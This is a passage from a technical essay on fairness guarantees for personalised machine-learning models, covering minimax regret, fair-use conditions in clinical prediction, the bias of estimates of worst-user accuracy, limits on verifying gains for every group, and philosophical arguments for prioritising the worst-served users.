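For types A, B and C, the regrets are 0, 2 and 15 points with system 1; 7, 7 and 2 points with system 2; and 4, 4 and 5 points with system 3. System 3 has the smallest maximum regret, at 5 points. Minimising the maximum error led to system 2, which leaves 90% of users with an error seven points higher than they could have.

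Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that minimising the worst-case error does not guarantee uniformly small regret, and propose minimising the largest regret directly. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) explains that in medical trials run at several sites, the worst-case squared error includes the noise in a site's outcomes, which no model can reduce. A few noisy sites can therefore dominate the objective, and the model overfits to them.

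Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, make the same argument for patients who have had different medical tests. They also note that subtracting e_i* doesn't change how systems rank on average, because it lowers every system's average by the same amount. In the example, each average falls by 8.4 points and system 1 still comes first. The subtraction matters only when the objective depends on the worst case. On three medical datasets, their method lowered the largest group loss by up to 79% and the largest regret by up to 95% compared with earlier methods. It also changed how groups share the model, so these gains are not due to regret alone.

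In practice nobody knows e_i*, and a small error in estimating it can change which system the developers choose. If they put type C's lowest reachable error at 27% instead of 30%, system 3's largest regret rises to 8 points while system 2's stays at 7, so they would choose system 2. Overestimating is more dangerous for type C. With an estimate of 42%, system 1's largest regret would be only 3 points, and they would choose it despite its 45% error for type C. Developers who had built system 2 or 3 could detect this mistake, since both get below 42%, but those who had built only system 1 could not. Konti and colleagues estimate each group's lowest reachable loss by training small models on that group's data and testing them on patients held out from training. They subtract a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for small groups, so that a group with few patients does not look harder to predict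 than it is.

A user can have zero regret and still be badly served. Konti and colleagues prove that extra tests never raise a group's lowest reachable loss if the model can ignore them, so patients can have a high lowest reachable loss simply because their doctors ordered few tests. Similarly, if every allowed reward model relies on shared features that cannot express someone's taste, that person's regret can be zero even though the model is no better than chance for them. Regret compares models given the available information and the allowed designs, so it does not measure whether either is adequate.

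### No user worse off than without personalisation

A more modest guarantee is that personalisation will not harm anyone. The benchmark is then the user's error under the generic model, with ε = 0. System 1 fails because it raises type C's error from 40% to 45%. System 2 fails because it raises the error of types A and B by two percentage points. System 3 passes because it lowers everyone's error, which makes it a Pareto improvement on the generic model. But the guarantee is weak if the generic model is poor. If the generic model got 50% of type C's cases wrong, system 1 would pass as well.

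Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, study this guarantee for models that ask for group attributes such as age, sex or HIV status. They borrow the term "fair use" from copyright law, for the conditions under which a developer may use such data. Let R_g(h_g) be group g's error when the model has the group's true attributes, R_g(h_g′) its error when the model has another group's attributes, and R_g(h_0) its error under a generic model trained without attributes. Fair use requires

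R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_0) for every group g (rationality)

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every pair of groups g and g′ (envy-freeness)

Members of a group would get better predictions by withholding their attributes if rationality fails, and by lying about them if envy-freeness fails. With m groups, checking rationality takes m comparisons and checking envy-freeness takes m(m − 1), so six groups need 36 in total. The error rates in the three-system example are enough to check rationality but not envy-freeness, which requires testing each type with the predictions meant for the others.

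A model for detecting sleep apnoea shows how a gain on average can break the rule. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with and without age and sex, and got these errors on the training data:

| Group | Patients | Without age and sex | With age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
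| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Overall error fell by one point, but error rose for young men and older women, who together make up 15% of the patients. This increase also appeared on test data.

One reason personalisation can make a model less accurate for some users is that simple models often add one correction for age and another for sex, and cannot represent combinations of the two. Suriyakumar and colleagues construct a case in which young men and older women all need the answer "yes", while young women and older men all need "no". The best model with separate corrections for age and sex makes 24 errors on 101 people, compared with 50 for the generic model. All 24 are young women, for whom the generic model made no errors.

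To find out how often this happens, the researchers trained models on six clinical datasets. When they used logistic regression with separate corrections, which they describe as the standard set-up for clinical prediction models, at least one group had a statistically significant fair-use violation in error rate on four datasets. Violations in how well the model ranked patients by risk appeared on five datasets, as did violations in how closely its predicted risks matched outcomes. Some of these violations may be due to chance, because the tests used a 10% significance level and each dataset had four to six groups. No method they tested for including the attributes avoided violations in every case. Training a separate model for each group removed all violations in error rate on one heart dataset, but on another dataset it raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30.

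Suriyakumar and colleagues also audited a model that uses sex and race to predict deaths among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Including the two attributes lowered the overall error by 1.4 points, to 27.1%, but raised the error by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men whose race was recorded as "other". The error for this last group would have been 5.6 points lower if their records had given any different race. For Black women, the error fell by 3.5 points, which met the rationality condition, but the model was still wrong for 55.5% of them, worse than chance. A separate model for Black women would have lowered their error by about 33 points. These figures are rough because the test set had only about 400 patients across six groups, but they show that a model can meet the rationality condition and still be very inaccurate when the generic model is poor.

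A violation also means that a better model for that group already exists, so the developers can fix it by giving the group that model. If each type in the three-system example used the system that works best for it, the errors would be 5%, 10% and 32%, and the average would be 9.2%, lower than for any single system. Similarly, Pillutla and colleagues train one model for each of several values of θ and let each user choose the one that works best on their own data. Letting users choose reduces the conflict between the guarantees, much as fully separate models would.

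### Guarantees for groups and guarantees for users

Most of the research above concerns groups, and a group guarantee is weaker than the same guarantee for each user. Suppose system 3 has an error of 20% for half of type C and 50% for the other half. The group's mean error is still 35%, so the system meets the 35% limit for groups, but its predictions are no better than chance for one user in twenty. By Markov's inequality, up to 70% of a group with a mean error of 35% could have an error of 50%. Fair use has the same limitation. Suriyakumar and colleagues call their conditions collective because they compare group averages, so some members can lose even when the group gains.

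Developers also have to choose the groups in advance. *Fair for All* (Krishnaswamy, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the attributes may be missing from the data, that anti-discrimination law may forbid their use, and that a single demographic label may cover subgroups that differ a lot. The min-max approach of Diana and colleagues avoids part of the legal problem, since it uses group membership during training but not when making predictions. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) pursues rationality and envy-freeness without group attributes, using an algorithm that divides the data itself. It reports no violations on any of its datasets, although methods with access to the attributes sometimes achieved larger gains for the group that benefited most.

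A guarantee for the groups or users in the training data may not extend to new ones. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) distinguishes the largest regret among the K observed groups from the largest regret in the whole population of groups. The population's largest regret can be much larger if rare groups are missing from the sample. A service that gains users every day needs a guarantee for the whole population.

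Allowing groups to overlap greatly increases their number. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, or 59,049 groups if a group may leave some attributes open, as "women over 60" does. Zhu and colleagues described their 1,481 sentence raters by twelve attributes. Even with two values each, these would give 4,096 combinations, far more than the number of raters. Separate models work only if the groups do not overlap, because otherwise one person could have several models. Diana and colleagues instead train one model and limit its error on every group. Tail averages can also be applied to groups. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) defines one in which no group may count for more than 1/α times its reference weight.

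Treating each user as a group of one avoids the need to choose groups and the problem of overlap between them, but each group then has very little data.

### Best-effort guarantees

Developers who do not know which groups matter might try to protect all of them, but a limit on error cannot do this, because any imperfect model has an error of 100% on the group made up of the cases it gets wrong. Krishnaswamy and colleagues therefore propose best-effort guarantees, which compare a model's accuracy on a group with that of the best available classifier for that group.

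They illustrate the idea with job candidates who have two visible traits, a and b, and one hidden attribute, such as gender. For one gender the right job depends only on a, and for the other only on b. The available classifiers use either a or b. If all eight combinations are equally common, a classifier that uses a is right for everyone of the first gender and half of the second, so its average accuracy is 75%. Choosing between the two classifiers at random for each candidate gives the same average, but accuracy is then 75% for each gender. This raises worst-group accuracy from 50% to 75% without lowering the average, and the developers don't need to know anyone's gender.

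This solution maximises the sum of ln u_i, where u_i is the probability that the randomised classifier is right about case i. The logarithm falls without limit as u_i approaches zero, so u_i stays above zero for every case that some available classifier gets right. The researchers prove that, for any group that an available classifier could handle perfectly, accuracy is at least the group's share of the data. They also prove that no method can guarantee more than this to all possible groups in general. For type C, with 10% of users, the guarantee is only 10% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip on a yes-or-no question.

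Krishnaswamy and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by protecting fewer groups, for example only those that a linear rule can separate from the rest of the data. Their second method minimises total error while allowing each such group at most γ more mistakes than its own best classifier would make. This allowance does not depend on the group's size. In tests on real datasets, the method came much closer to each group's best classifier than standard training did.

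## How many observations it takes to know how well one user is served

The guarantees in the previous section are about a user's true error, but developers only see scores on a limited number of test cases. Averaging over many users cancels most of the noise in these scores. Taking the lowest score amplifies it, because the lowest scorers include users who were unlucky in their test cases. Worst-user accuracy measured this way is too low on average, even if the model serves everyone equally well.

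### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of 65% for every user, and its developers test it on n comparisons per user. Each user's score then varies around 65% with a standard error of

√(0.65 × 0.35 / n)

If a model's true accuracy is 65% for every user, a score measured on n = 10 comparisons has a standard error of 15.1 points. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the lowest tenth are at least 1.28 standard errors below the mean, and they average φ(1.28) / 0.1 = 0.1755 / 0.1 = 1.755 standard errors below it, where φ is the normal density. The bottom tenth of users will therefore appear to have an accuracy of 65 − 1.755 × 15.1 = 38.5% (the exact binomial calculation gives 37.4%). This is worse than chance, although the model serves these users as well as everyone else. With 1,875 comparisons each, the standard error is 1.1 points and the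 bottom tenth appears to score 63.1%.

| Comparisons per user | Standard error | Bottom tenth | Lowest of 100 users | Lowest of 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.1 points | 38.5% | 27% | 16% |
| 100 | 4.8 points | 56.6% | 53% | 50% |
| 1,875 | 1.1 points | 63.1% | 62% | 61% |

The lowest score keeps falling as the number of users grows, so a service can look worse just because it has more users. Bottom-10% scores don't have this problem, but for reward models they still mean little without the number of comparisons per user.

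*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the highest of several noisy averages tends to overestimate the highest true average. Likewise, the lowest score is too low on average unless the truly worst user is certain to get it. No estimator is unbiased in general, because a reasonable estimate changes smoothly with the data, while the true minimum has a kink wherever a different user becomes the worst served.

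*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulates clinical trials of a drug that does not work in one subgroup. The standard estimate for that subgroup was unbiased, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. When the subgroup was instead chosen after seeing the data, because it looked worst, the estimate was biased and its intervals contained the true effect only 81% of the time. In 51% of the trials, the subgroup that looked worst was the one in which the drug did not work.

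Measures of the gap between groups err in the same way. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated six such measures, including the difference between the best and worst groups, and all six exaggerated the gap. The exaggeration grew when they divided the same 5,000 people into more groups. A model could therefore seem to treat speakers of different languages less equally than people of different ages just because there are more languages than age groups.

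### Corrections and their limits

One remedy is to give each user a confidence interval wide enough to allow for the number of users. For 95% confidence in all N intervals at once, each interval may miss its user's true accuracy with probability 0.05/N. Worst-user accuracy then lies between the lowest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. With 1,000 users, the margin is 4.06 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. At ten comparisons per user, that is 61 points, which is too wide to be useful. A margin of five points takes about 350 comparisons for a single user, 1,500 each for 1,000 users and 2,700 each for a million. The number per user grows slowly, but 1,000 users need 1.5 million comparisons in total, and an algorithm that tests users during training needs test labels as well as training labels.

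Tests that are too small also make negative results hard to interpret. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found no training method that consistently improved results for the worst-served group of patients, but notes that its groups may have been too small to reveal real differences.

Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the test data, still exaggerate differences between groups because resampling adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with a true accuracy of 80% in every group. In 1,000 runs, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero. Subtracting the sampling noise once did not help, but after both layers were subtracted, the intervals contained zero in 99.7% of runs. On census data, the ordinary intervals ruled out the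 possibility that a model recognised high earners equally often across races or age groups, but the corrected intervals did not. Developers can use the correction to test whether users differ at all, but not to identify which users are badly served.

Developers can also split each user's comparisons in half, using one half to pick the worst user and the other to score that user. If every user has the same accuracy, this gives the right answer on average, since it does not matter whom they pick. Otherwise they sometimes pick the wrong user, which makes the result too high on average. Suppose 99 users have an accuracy of 65%, one has 45%, and each has 20 comparisons. Without splitting, the lowest of the 100 scores averages about 36%, nine points too low. Splitting the comparisons into two sets of ten gives an average of about 62%, 17 points too high, because the developers pick the right user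 only 13% of the time. As van Hasselt shows, the bias from splitting can exceed the bias it was meant to remove. The score from the second half is still an unbiased estimate of the accuracy for the user they picked.

Hierarchical estimates pull each score towards a prediction, such as the average over all users, and pull harder when the score is noisy. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use the standard formula

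estimate_i = w_i × score_i + (1 − w_i) × prediction_i, where w_i = σ² / (σ² + d_i)

Here σ² is the variance of the true accuracies around their predictions, and d_i is the squared standard error of the score. Suppose users' true accuracies vary around 65% with a standard deviation of 5 points. With ten comparisons each, w = 25 / (25 + 227.5), or about 0.10, so a user who scores 40% gets an estimate of 62.5%. That is a sensible estimate for most users with this score, but it fails to identify anyone whose accuracy really is 40%. The estimates also vary less than the true accuracies. In this example, the lowest tenth of true accuracies averages 56%, compared with 37% for the lowest tenth of raw scores and 62% for the lowest tenth of hierarchical estimates.

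Using additional information can make estimates from few observations more accurate. Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 graded answers each. Pulling the scores towards a common average barely helped. When the estimates also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and the grouping of tasks into benchmarks, the typical error fell from 8.2 to 5.9 points. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Developers can also use the overall average as the estimate for every group. *SureMap* (2024) notes that this estimate is biased unless the model performs equally well for all groups, but can still do well on small samples because it varies so little.

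Tail accuracy is more stable than the minimum, and its bias does not grow with the number of users. But with ten comparisons per user, the bias in the first example was still 26 points. Developers can compare the measured tail with the tail that chance alone would produce, as in the earlier Amazon reviewer example. A single badly served user among a thousand also has little effect on a 10% tail.

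None of these corrections helps if the test cases are unrepresentative. Kawano and colleagues simulated this with people's ratings of chatbot responses, sampling rejected responses about twice as often as others. The bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. A service that learns about its accuracy mainly from complaints would have the same problem.

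### Verifying that every group gains

Checking that personalisation harms nobody is harder than measuring one model, because the developers have to detect small differences between two models in every group. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, define the benefit of personalisation as the smallest gain of any group:

benefit = min over groups g of [R_g(h_0) − R_g(h_p)]

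Here h_p is the personalised model, and R_g and h_0 are defined as in the fair-use conditions. If the benefit is negative, the model violates rationality for at least one group.

They illustrate this with a classifier trained on census data, with and without sex, race and immigration status. On 24,720 people held out for the audit, including the three attributes lowered the overall error from 19.5% to 19.3%. But error rose for six of the eight groups. For one group of 667 non-white men it rose from 21.6% to 24.4%, a net increase of about 19 misclassified people. The smallest measured benefit across the groups is biased downwards, like the lowest score, because it is the minimum of noisy numbers. However, the same group's error also rose by 2.0 points on the training data, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation.

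Monteiro Paes and colleagues then ask when any test could distinguish a model that harms some group from one that improves accuracy by at least ε for every group. A test can approve a harmful model or reject a beneficial one. With d groups of m people each, the worst-case sum of these two error rates is at least

1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d

A test that ignored the data would have false-positive and false-negative rates that sum to 100%. A loss is hard to detect when it falls on a single group that could be any of the d groups, so testing gets harder as the number of groups grows. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and halves the number of people in each.

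For ε = 1 point and a dataset of roughly everyone on Earth (8 billion people), 18 attributes give 262,144 groups of about 30,500 people, and the bound is 13%. With 19 attributes, the bound rises to 97%, so no test is reliable without further assumptions. With 50,000 records, the limit is three attributes. The paper's rule of thumb, that each group should contain more people than there are groups, can be far too lenient. Four attributes and 50,000 records give 16 groups of 3,125 people, which satisfies the rule, but the bound is 53%.

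These limits hold for the least favourable data, and real data may be easier. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, derive a bound that takes into account how the gain varies between individuals. It applies to the average of the two error rates, which is 50% for guessing. For classification with k yes-or-no attributes, keeping this average down to v requires at least

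m = ln(1 + 4 × 2^k × (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

people per group. For two attributes, ε = 1 point and v = 25%, this is about 16,100. The formula describes two models that disagree about every case. If they disagree about only a share q of cases, the same derivation replaces ε² with ε²/q, and for q = 5% the requirement falls to about 800. Developers can therefore verify small gains more easily when personalisation changes few predictions.

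For models that predict a number, ε²/σ² replaces ln(1 + ε²) if individual gains follow a normal distribution with variance σ². A test can handle more attributes when the gains vary less. Cornelis and colleagues compared the two kinds of task on 13,337 intensive-care patients, adding age and race to models of how long patients stay. When the model only predicted whether a stay would exceed three days, the model's error rose by 2.2 points for younger non-white patients, but any test for a gain of 0.2 points in every group would have an average error rate of at least 40%. When it predicted the length of stay, all four groups gained and the lower bound on the test's error rate was below 5%. A low bound only means that a reliable test may exist. The smallest measured gain was 0.0021, too close to the required 0.002 to be convincing.

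The same paper extends the analysis to explanations that rank a model's inputs by importance. By its measures, an explanation is good if keeping only the top-ranked inputs preserves the prediction and removing them changes it. Cornelis and colleagues construct cases in which personalisation leaves every group's accuracy unchanged but improves the explanations for one group and worsens them for another, so checking accuracy does not show whether explanations have improved. In the length-of-stay model, the measured gain in explanation quality when only the top inputs were kept was at least 0.19 in every group, far larger than the gain in prediction. But it varied so much between patients that the bound exceeded 40%, and nobody could verify the larger gain.

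### Testing subpopulations that nobody has named

Developers can avoid listing groups by measuring the model's performance on the worst subpopulation above a given size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define subpopulations by attributes Z, such as age and race, and require each to make up at least a share α of the population, with developers choosing both Z and α. The worst such subpopulation consists of the people with the highest expected loss given Z, so its mean loss is the tail average for a share α.

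Li and colleagues train a second model on part of the test data to predict the loss from Z, because ranking people by their observed losses would make the worst cases all the cases the model got wrong. They apply the second model to the rest of the data, select the share α with the highest predicted losses, and correct the predictions using the actual losses. The result is roughly the mean actual loss of the people predicted to do worst. They then swap the parts and average the results. As with splitting the data to find the worst user, the estimate will be too optimistic if the second model fails to find the people who do worst.

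The method can also start from a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest α for which the model meets it. In the three-system example, system 3's error is at most 20% for every subpopulation that includes at least 29% of users, although its error for type C alone is 35%.

In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues (2021) tested models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. On the worst 5%, every model's error was six times its average. They also compared four classifiers of land use in satellite images from 2002 to 2013. One had the lowest average loss, but another did best on the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, the second classifier had the lowest loss overall and was the most accurate on images from Africa, where all four did badly. This is one comparison of four models, but it suggests that the worst-case estimate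 can reveal weaknesses that the average does not show.

Shrinking the share α to a single user brings back the original problem. Li and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to 1/α, and they conjecture that this is fundamental because only a share α of the data bears on the worst case. With 1,000 users, ten comparisons each and an accuracy of about 65%, a 10% tail contains 1,000 comparisons and has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A 1% tail contains 100 comparisons and has a standard error of 4.8 points. At 0.1%, the tail is one user with ten comparisons, and the standard error is back to 15 points, even if the developers have correctly identified the worst-served user.

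## Moral arguments for guaranteeing accuracy to every user

Even when developers know which users a model serves badly, helping those users can make the model worse for everyone else, so whether to help them is a moral question. Developers who judge models by average accuracy have already taken a moral position. Diaz points out that ranking systems by their mean score is utilitarian because it adds up benefits without regard to who receives them. Librarians, by contrast, often have codes of ethics that commit them to equal access. Five moral arguments favour a guarantee for every user, but they differ in which guarantee they support and how much accuracy other users would have to give up.

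Suppose a shared model has an accuracy of 60% for one user and 95% for each of a million others. The developers can raise the one user's accuracy to 70%, but only by lowering everyone else's to 94%. Worst-user accuracy would rise by ten points, and average accuracy would fall by just under one. If each user gives the model 1,000 cases a year, the one user would see 100 fewer errors and each of the others ten more, or about ten million more in total.

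### Choosing without knowing which user one will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair principles for a society are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they will have in it. For a personalised model, the argument runs:

1. A choice between systems is fair if users would make it without knowing which user they will be.
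2. Behind the veil, users do not know how likely they are to be the worst-served user.
3. People who do not know the probabilities, and who could end up with a very bad outcome, should choose the option whose worst outcome is best.
4. So the fair system is the one with the highest worst-user accuracy.

On this argument, the developers should help the one user, whatever the number of people who lose a point.

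The veil is a test of impartiality, not a contract, so premise 1 survives the objection that the choice cannot bind anyone because nobody has actually made it. The veil stops the million well-served users from favouring a system just because it suits them. It must be thinner than Rawls's, which hides even people's ideas of a good life. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that people choosing between models must at least know what counts as a loss for them, and leaves open whether they would still choose the same principles.

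The economist John Harsanyi rejected premise 2. He argued that an impartial person should assume an equal chance of being anyone and then maximise expected utility, which is the same as maximising the average utility of all users. In the example, the chooser has one chance in 1,000,001 of gaining ten points and would otherwise lose one, so helping the one user is a bad bet. Rawls denied that people behind his veil would know such probabilities. This may be reasonable for a society's basic principles, but developers know roughly how many users they have. If they hid the numbers, the choosers could not distinguish a system that fails one user from one that fails half a million.

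Cousins restates the disagreement as a game. One player designs a world, and an opponent then decides whose life the designer will lead in it. If the opponent can choose any life, the designer should make the worst life as good as possible. If the opponent must give every life an equal chance, the designer should maximise the average. Weaker limits on the opponent lead to measures in between, including tail averages.

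Harsanyi also attacked premise 3, arguing that someone who always guarded against the worst outcome would turn down a good job in another city in case the flight there crashed. Rawls agreed that guarding against the worst outcome is a poor general rule, but he defended it for choices in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and could face outcomes they could not accept. Few choices between personalised models have all three features.

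People can also be cautious without looking only at the worst outcome. Rigobon's objective covers the range between the two positions:

L(λ) = (1/λ) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(λ ℓ_i)]

Here ℓ_i is person i's loss, n is the number of people and λ measures the chooser's aversion to risk. L approaches the average loss as λ approaches zero, and the largest loss as λ grows. If the losses are error rates in percentage points, helping the one user in the example lowers L only when λ is above about 0.37. At that level of risk aversion, the chooser counts each point of error about 45% more heavily than the point before, so the fortieth point counts over 300,000 times as much as the sixth.

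Philosophers still disagree about what people would choose behind Rawls's own veil. Johan Gustafsson argues that they would not choose Rawls's principle. In *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) reply that Gustafsson's models treat a collective choice like an individual's and so assume the utilitarian answer from the start.

### Experiments with the veil of ignorance

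Experiments can partly show which principle people choose when they don't know their own position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three bots, although only the participants in study 4 knew that the others were bots. Some members' fields had more trees than others. Participants chose between an AI assistant that helped the most disadvantaged members and one that collected as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose before they knew which field they would get, and others chose afterwards.

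In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the disadvantaged, with odds between 2.2 and 9.3 times those of participants who knew their field. In study 5, where the options were labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", the researchers found no significant effect.

The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In study 2, some people who had chosen help for the disadvantaged now had a good field and would have earned more by switching. Among them, 66% of the people who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. Among participants who had chosen the largest harvest and then received a poor field, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept their choice.

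In study 1, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in what people chose behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in their explanations accounted for 51.2%. The result therefore supports Rawls's conclusion better than it supports premise 3, which is about caution. But participants gave their explanations only after seeing the harvest, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. The veil also had an effect in study 4, where fairness should have mattered less because participants knew the other members were bots.

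These studies provide little evidence about the example with a million users, because participants had one chance in four of getting the worst field. They also had only two options, whereas an older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer offered four. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes its design, in which 34 groups of five students considered four ways of distributing income: raising the lowest income as far as possible, maximising the average, maximising the average above a guaranteed minimum, and maximising the average with a cap on inequality. According to Weidinger and colleagues, Frohlich and his co-workers found support for principles that combine a floor with maximisation. Weidinger and colleagues did not offer participants such a principle, but they suggest testing one for AI. People who want a floor may choose help for the worst off when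 the only alternative is pure maximisation, so the choices in the tree experiment could reflect support for either a floor or priority for the worst off.

### Extra weight for the worst served

A floor is not the only position between the average and the minimum. The philosopher Derek Parfit described another, the priority view, which gives benefits more weight the worse off the people are who receive them:

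1. A benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is.
2. A user with low accuracy is worse off than a user with high accuracy.
3. So a gain of one point matters more for a user with low accuracy than for a user with high accuracy.

Utilitarians reject premise 1. They can agree that a meal does more good for a hungry person than for a well-fed one, and O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, notes that they favour some equality for this reason. But they give equal gains in well-being equal weight, however badly off the recipient is. Defenders of priority give more weight to gains for people who are badly off, because they think helping them is more urgent. Premise 2 assumes that people who are badly served are badly off, which is often false and is the basis of a later objection.

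Even if both premises hold, they support giving the worst-off user extra weight, not absolute precedence. In the example, that user's error falls from 40% to 30%, and everyone else's rises from 5% to 6%. The weight needed to favour this change can be calculated by raising each user's error to a power before adding them up, as in the power means above.

| How errors count | Most users who may lose one point so that one user gains ten |
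|---|---|
| In proportion (the average) | 10 |
| Squared | 63 |
| Cubed | 406 |
| To the power 7.2 | about 1 million |
| Only the largest error (min-max) | no limit |

With squared errors, for example, the one user's gain counts as 40² − 30² = 700 and each loss as 6² − 5² = 11, so the gain can justify at most 63 losses. Someone who holds the priority view can defend any of these powers, but squaring and cubing already give the worst-served users considerable weight, and both rule out helping one user by making a million others worse off. Cousins places the priority view between utilitarianism, which critics say gives no reason to redistribute, and the worst-case view, which they say ignores everyone except the most disadvantaged.

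### Justification to each person

Priority still involves adding up benefits to different people. A common criticism of utilitarianism, which *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) repeats, is that such sums ignore the fact that people are distinct individuals. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon avoids them by requiring that a principle be justifiable to each person taken singly:

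1. Developers should choose a system that they can justify to each person it affects.
2. In doing so they may compare one individual's complaint with another's, but they may not add up complaints, since nobody suffers the sum.
3. A complaint is stronger the more a person loses and the worse off that loss leaves them.
4. So developers should choose the system to which the strongest individual complaint is weakest.

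If the developers do nothing, the one user can complain of missing out on ten points and being left at 60%. If they act, each of the others can complain of losing one point and being left at 94%. The one user's complaint is stronger than any other user's, so the developers should act, even if a billion people would each lose a point.

This view can conflict with the min-max objective because it depends on the size of each loss. Suppose the developers could raise the worst-served user's accuracy from 60% to 61% by lowering another user's from 95% to 75%. The change would improve the min-max objective, but under premise 3 the second user's loss of 20 points may well outweigh the first user's gain of one point, even though the second user remains better served.

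Most of the controversy is about premise 2, because many people think the number of people affected matters. John Taurek argued that someone who can save either one person or five strangers could fairly toss a coin, since each person would lose as much as any other. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in neonatal care, asked members of the public about a lifeboat that could reach either one person or five. The overwhelming majority sent it to the five. Scanlon can accept this answer without adding up complaints. If the one person's complaint balances that of one of the five, ignoring the other four would treat their lives as making no difference, so their presence breaks the tie.

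A tie-break does not help when the complaints are unequal. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician at a television station is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should not wait, however many people are watching. Most readers agree, but the losses in that example differ in kind, whereas losses of ten points of accuracy and one point differ only by a factor of ten. Some philosophers allow smaller complaints to be added up if each is serious enough to be relevant to the larger one. If a one-point loss is relevant to a ten-point loss, the combined complaints of the million users who would each lose one point easily outweigh the complaint of the user who would lose ten.

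### Accuracy good enough for use

A fourth argument concerns whether a product works for someone at all:

1. Below some level of accuracy, a product is useless for its purpose.
2. People who cannot use a product that others rely on lack something important.
3. Above that level, further accuracy matters much less.
4. So developers should bring every user up to that level before improving the model for anyone else.

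*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) formally states the requirement that each group's expected utility be above a threshold t.

Such a level exists for some products, although critics of premise 1 doubt it, and it differs from person to person. Suppose that dictating a word takes half a second, correcting a wrong word takes four seconds, and typing a word takes two. Dictation then saves time if 0.5 + 4e is less than 2, where e is the error rate, so its accuracy must be above 62.5%. For a fast typist who needs one second per word, it must be above 87.5%. Someone who cannot type may be glad of dictation at 50% accuracy.

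Premise 3 is false if it means that accuracy above the usable level has no value. With the same timings, a fall from 95% to 94% raises the time per word from 0.70 to 0.74 seconds, making every well-served user about 6% slower. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that getting someone to a usable level matters more than speeding up someone who is already there. But under that claim, the developers must again ask how many people would lose accuracy.

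The conclusion also needs a qualification when the developers cannot bring everyone up to the level. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe ten people who each need five units of food to survive and have 40 units between them. Equal shares of four units would kill everyone, while unequal shares could save eight. The same can happen with labelled examples. If each of ten users needs 500 examples for a usable model and the developers can afford 4,000, equal shares leave all ten without a usable model. Giving eight users 500 each leaves the other two with nothing, so the worst-served users have no guarantee of accuracy.

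In the example with a million users, whether the developers should help the one user depends on the level of accuracy at which the product becomes usable. If the level is 65%, the argument requires the trade, because the product becomes usable for the one user and everyone else stays above the level. If it is 80%, the argument gives no reason for the trade, because the one user gains ten points but the product still does not work for them. If it is 94.5%, the argument forbids the trade, because a million people would fall below the level.

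### A fair return for data and payment

The four arguments so far apply to anyone affected by the model. A fifth applies to people who have helped to build it or pay for it:

1. Users supply data or money without which the product would not exist.
2. Whoever benefits from people's contributions to a common project owes them a fair return.
3. A fair return for a contribution to a product is a product that works for the contributor.
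4. So developers owe each contributing user a product that works.

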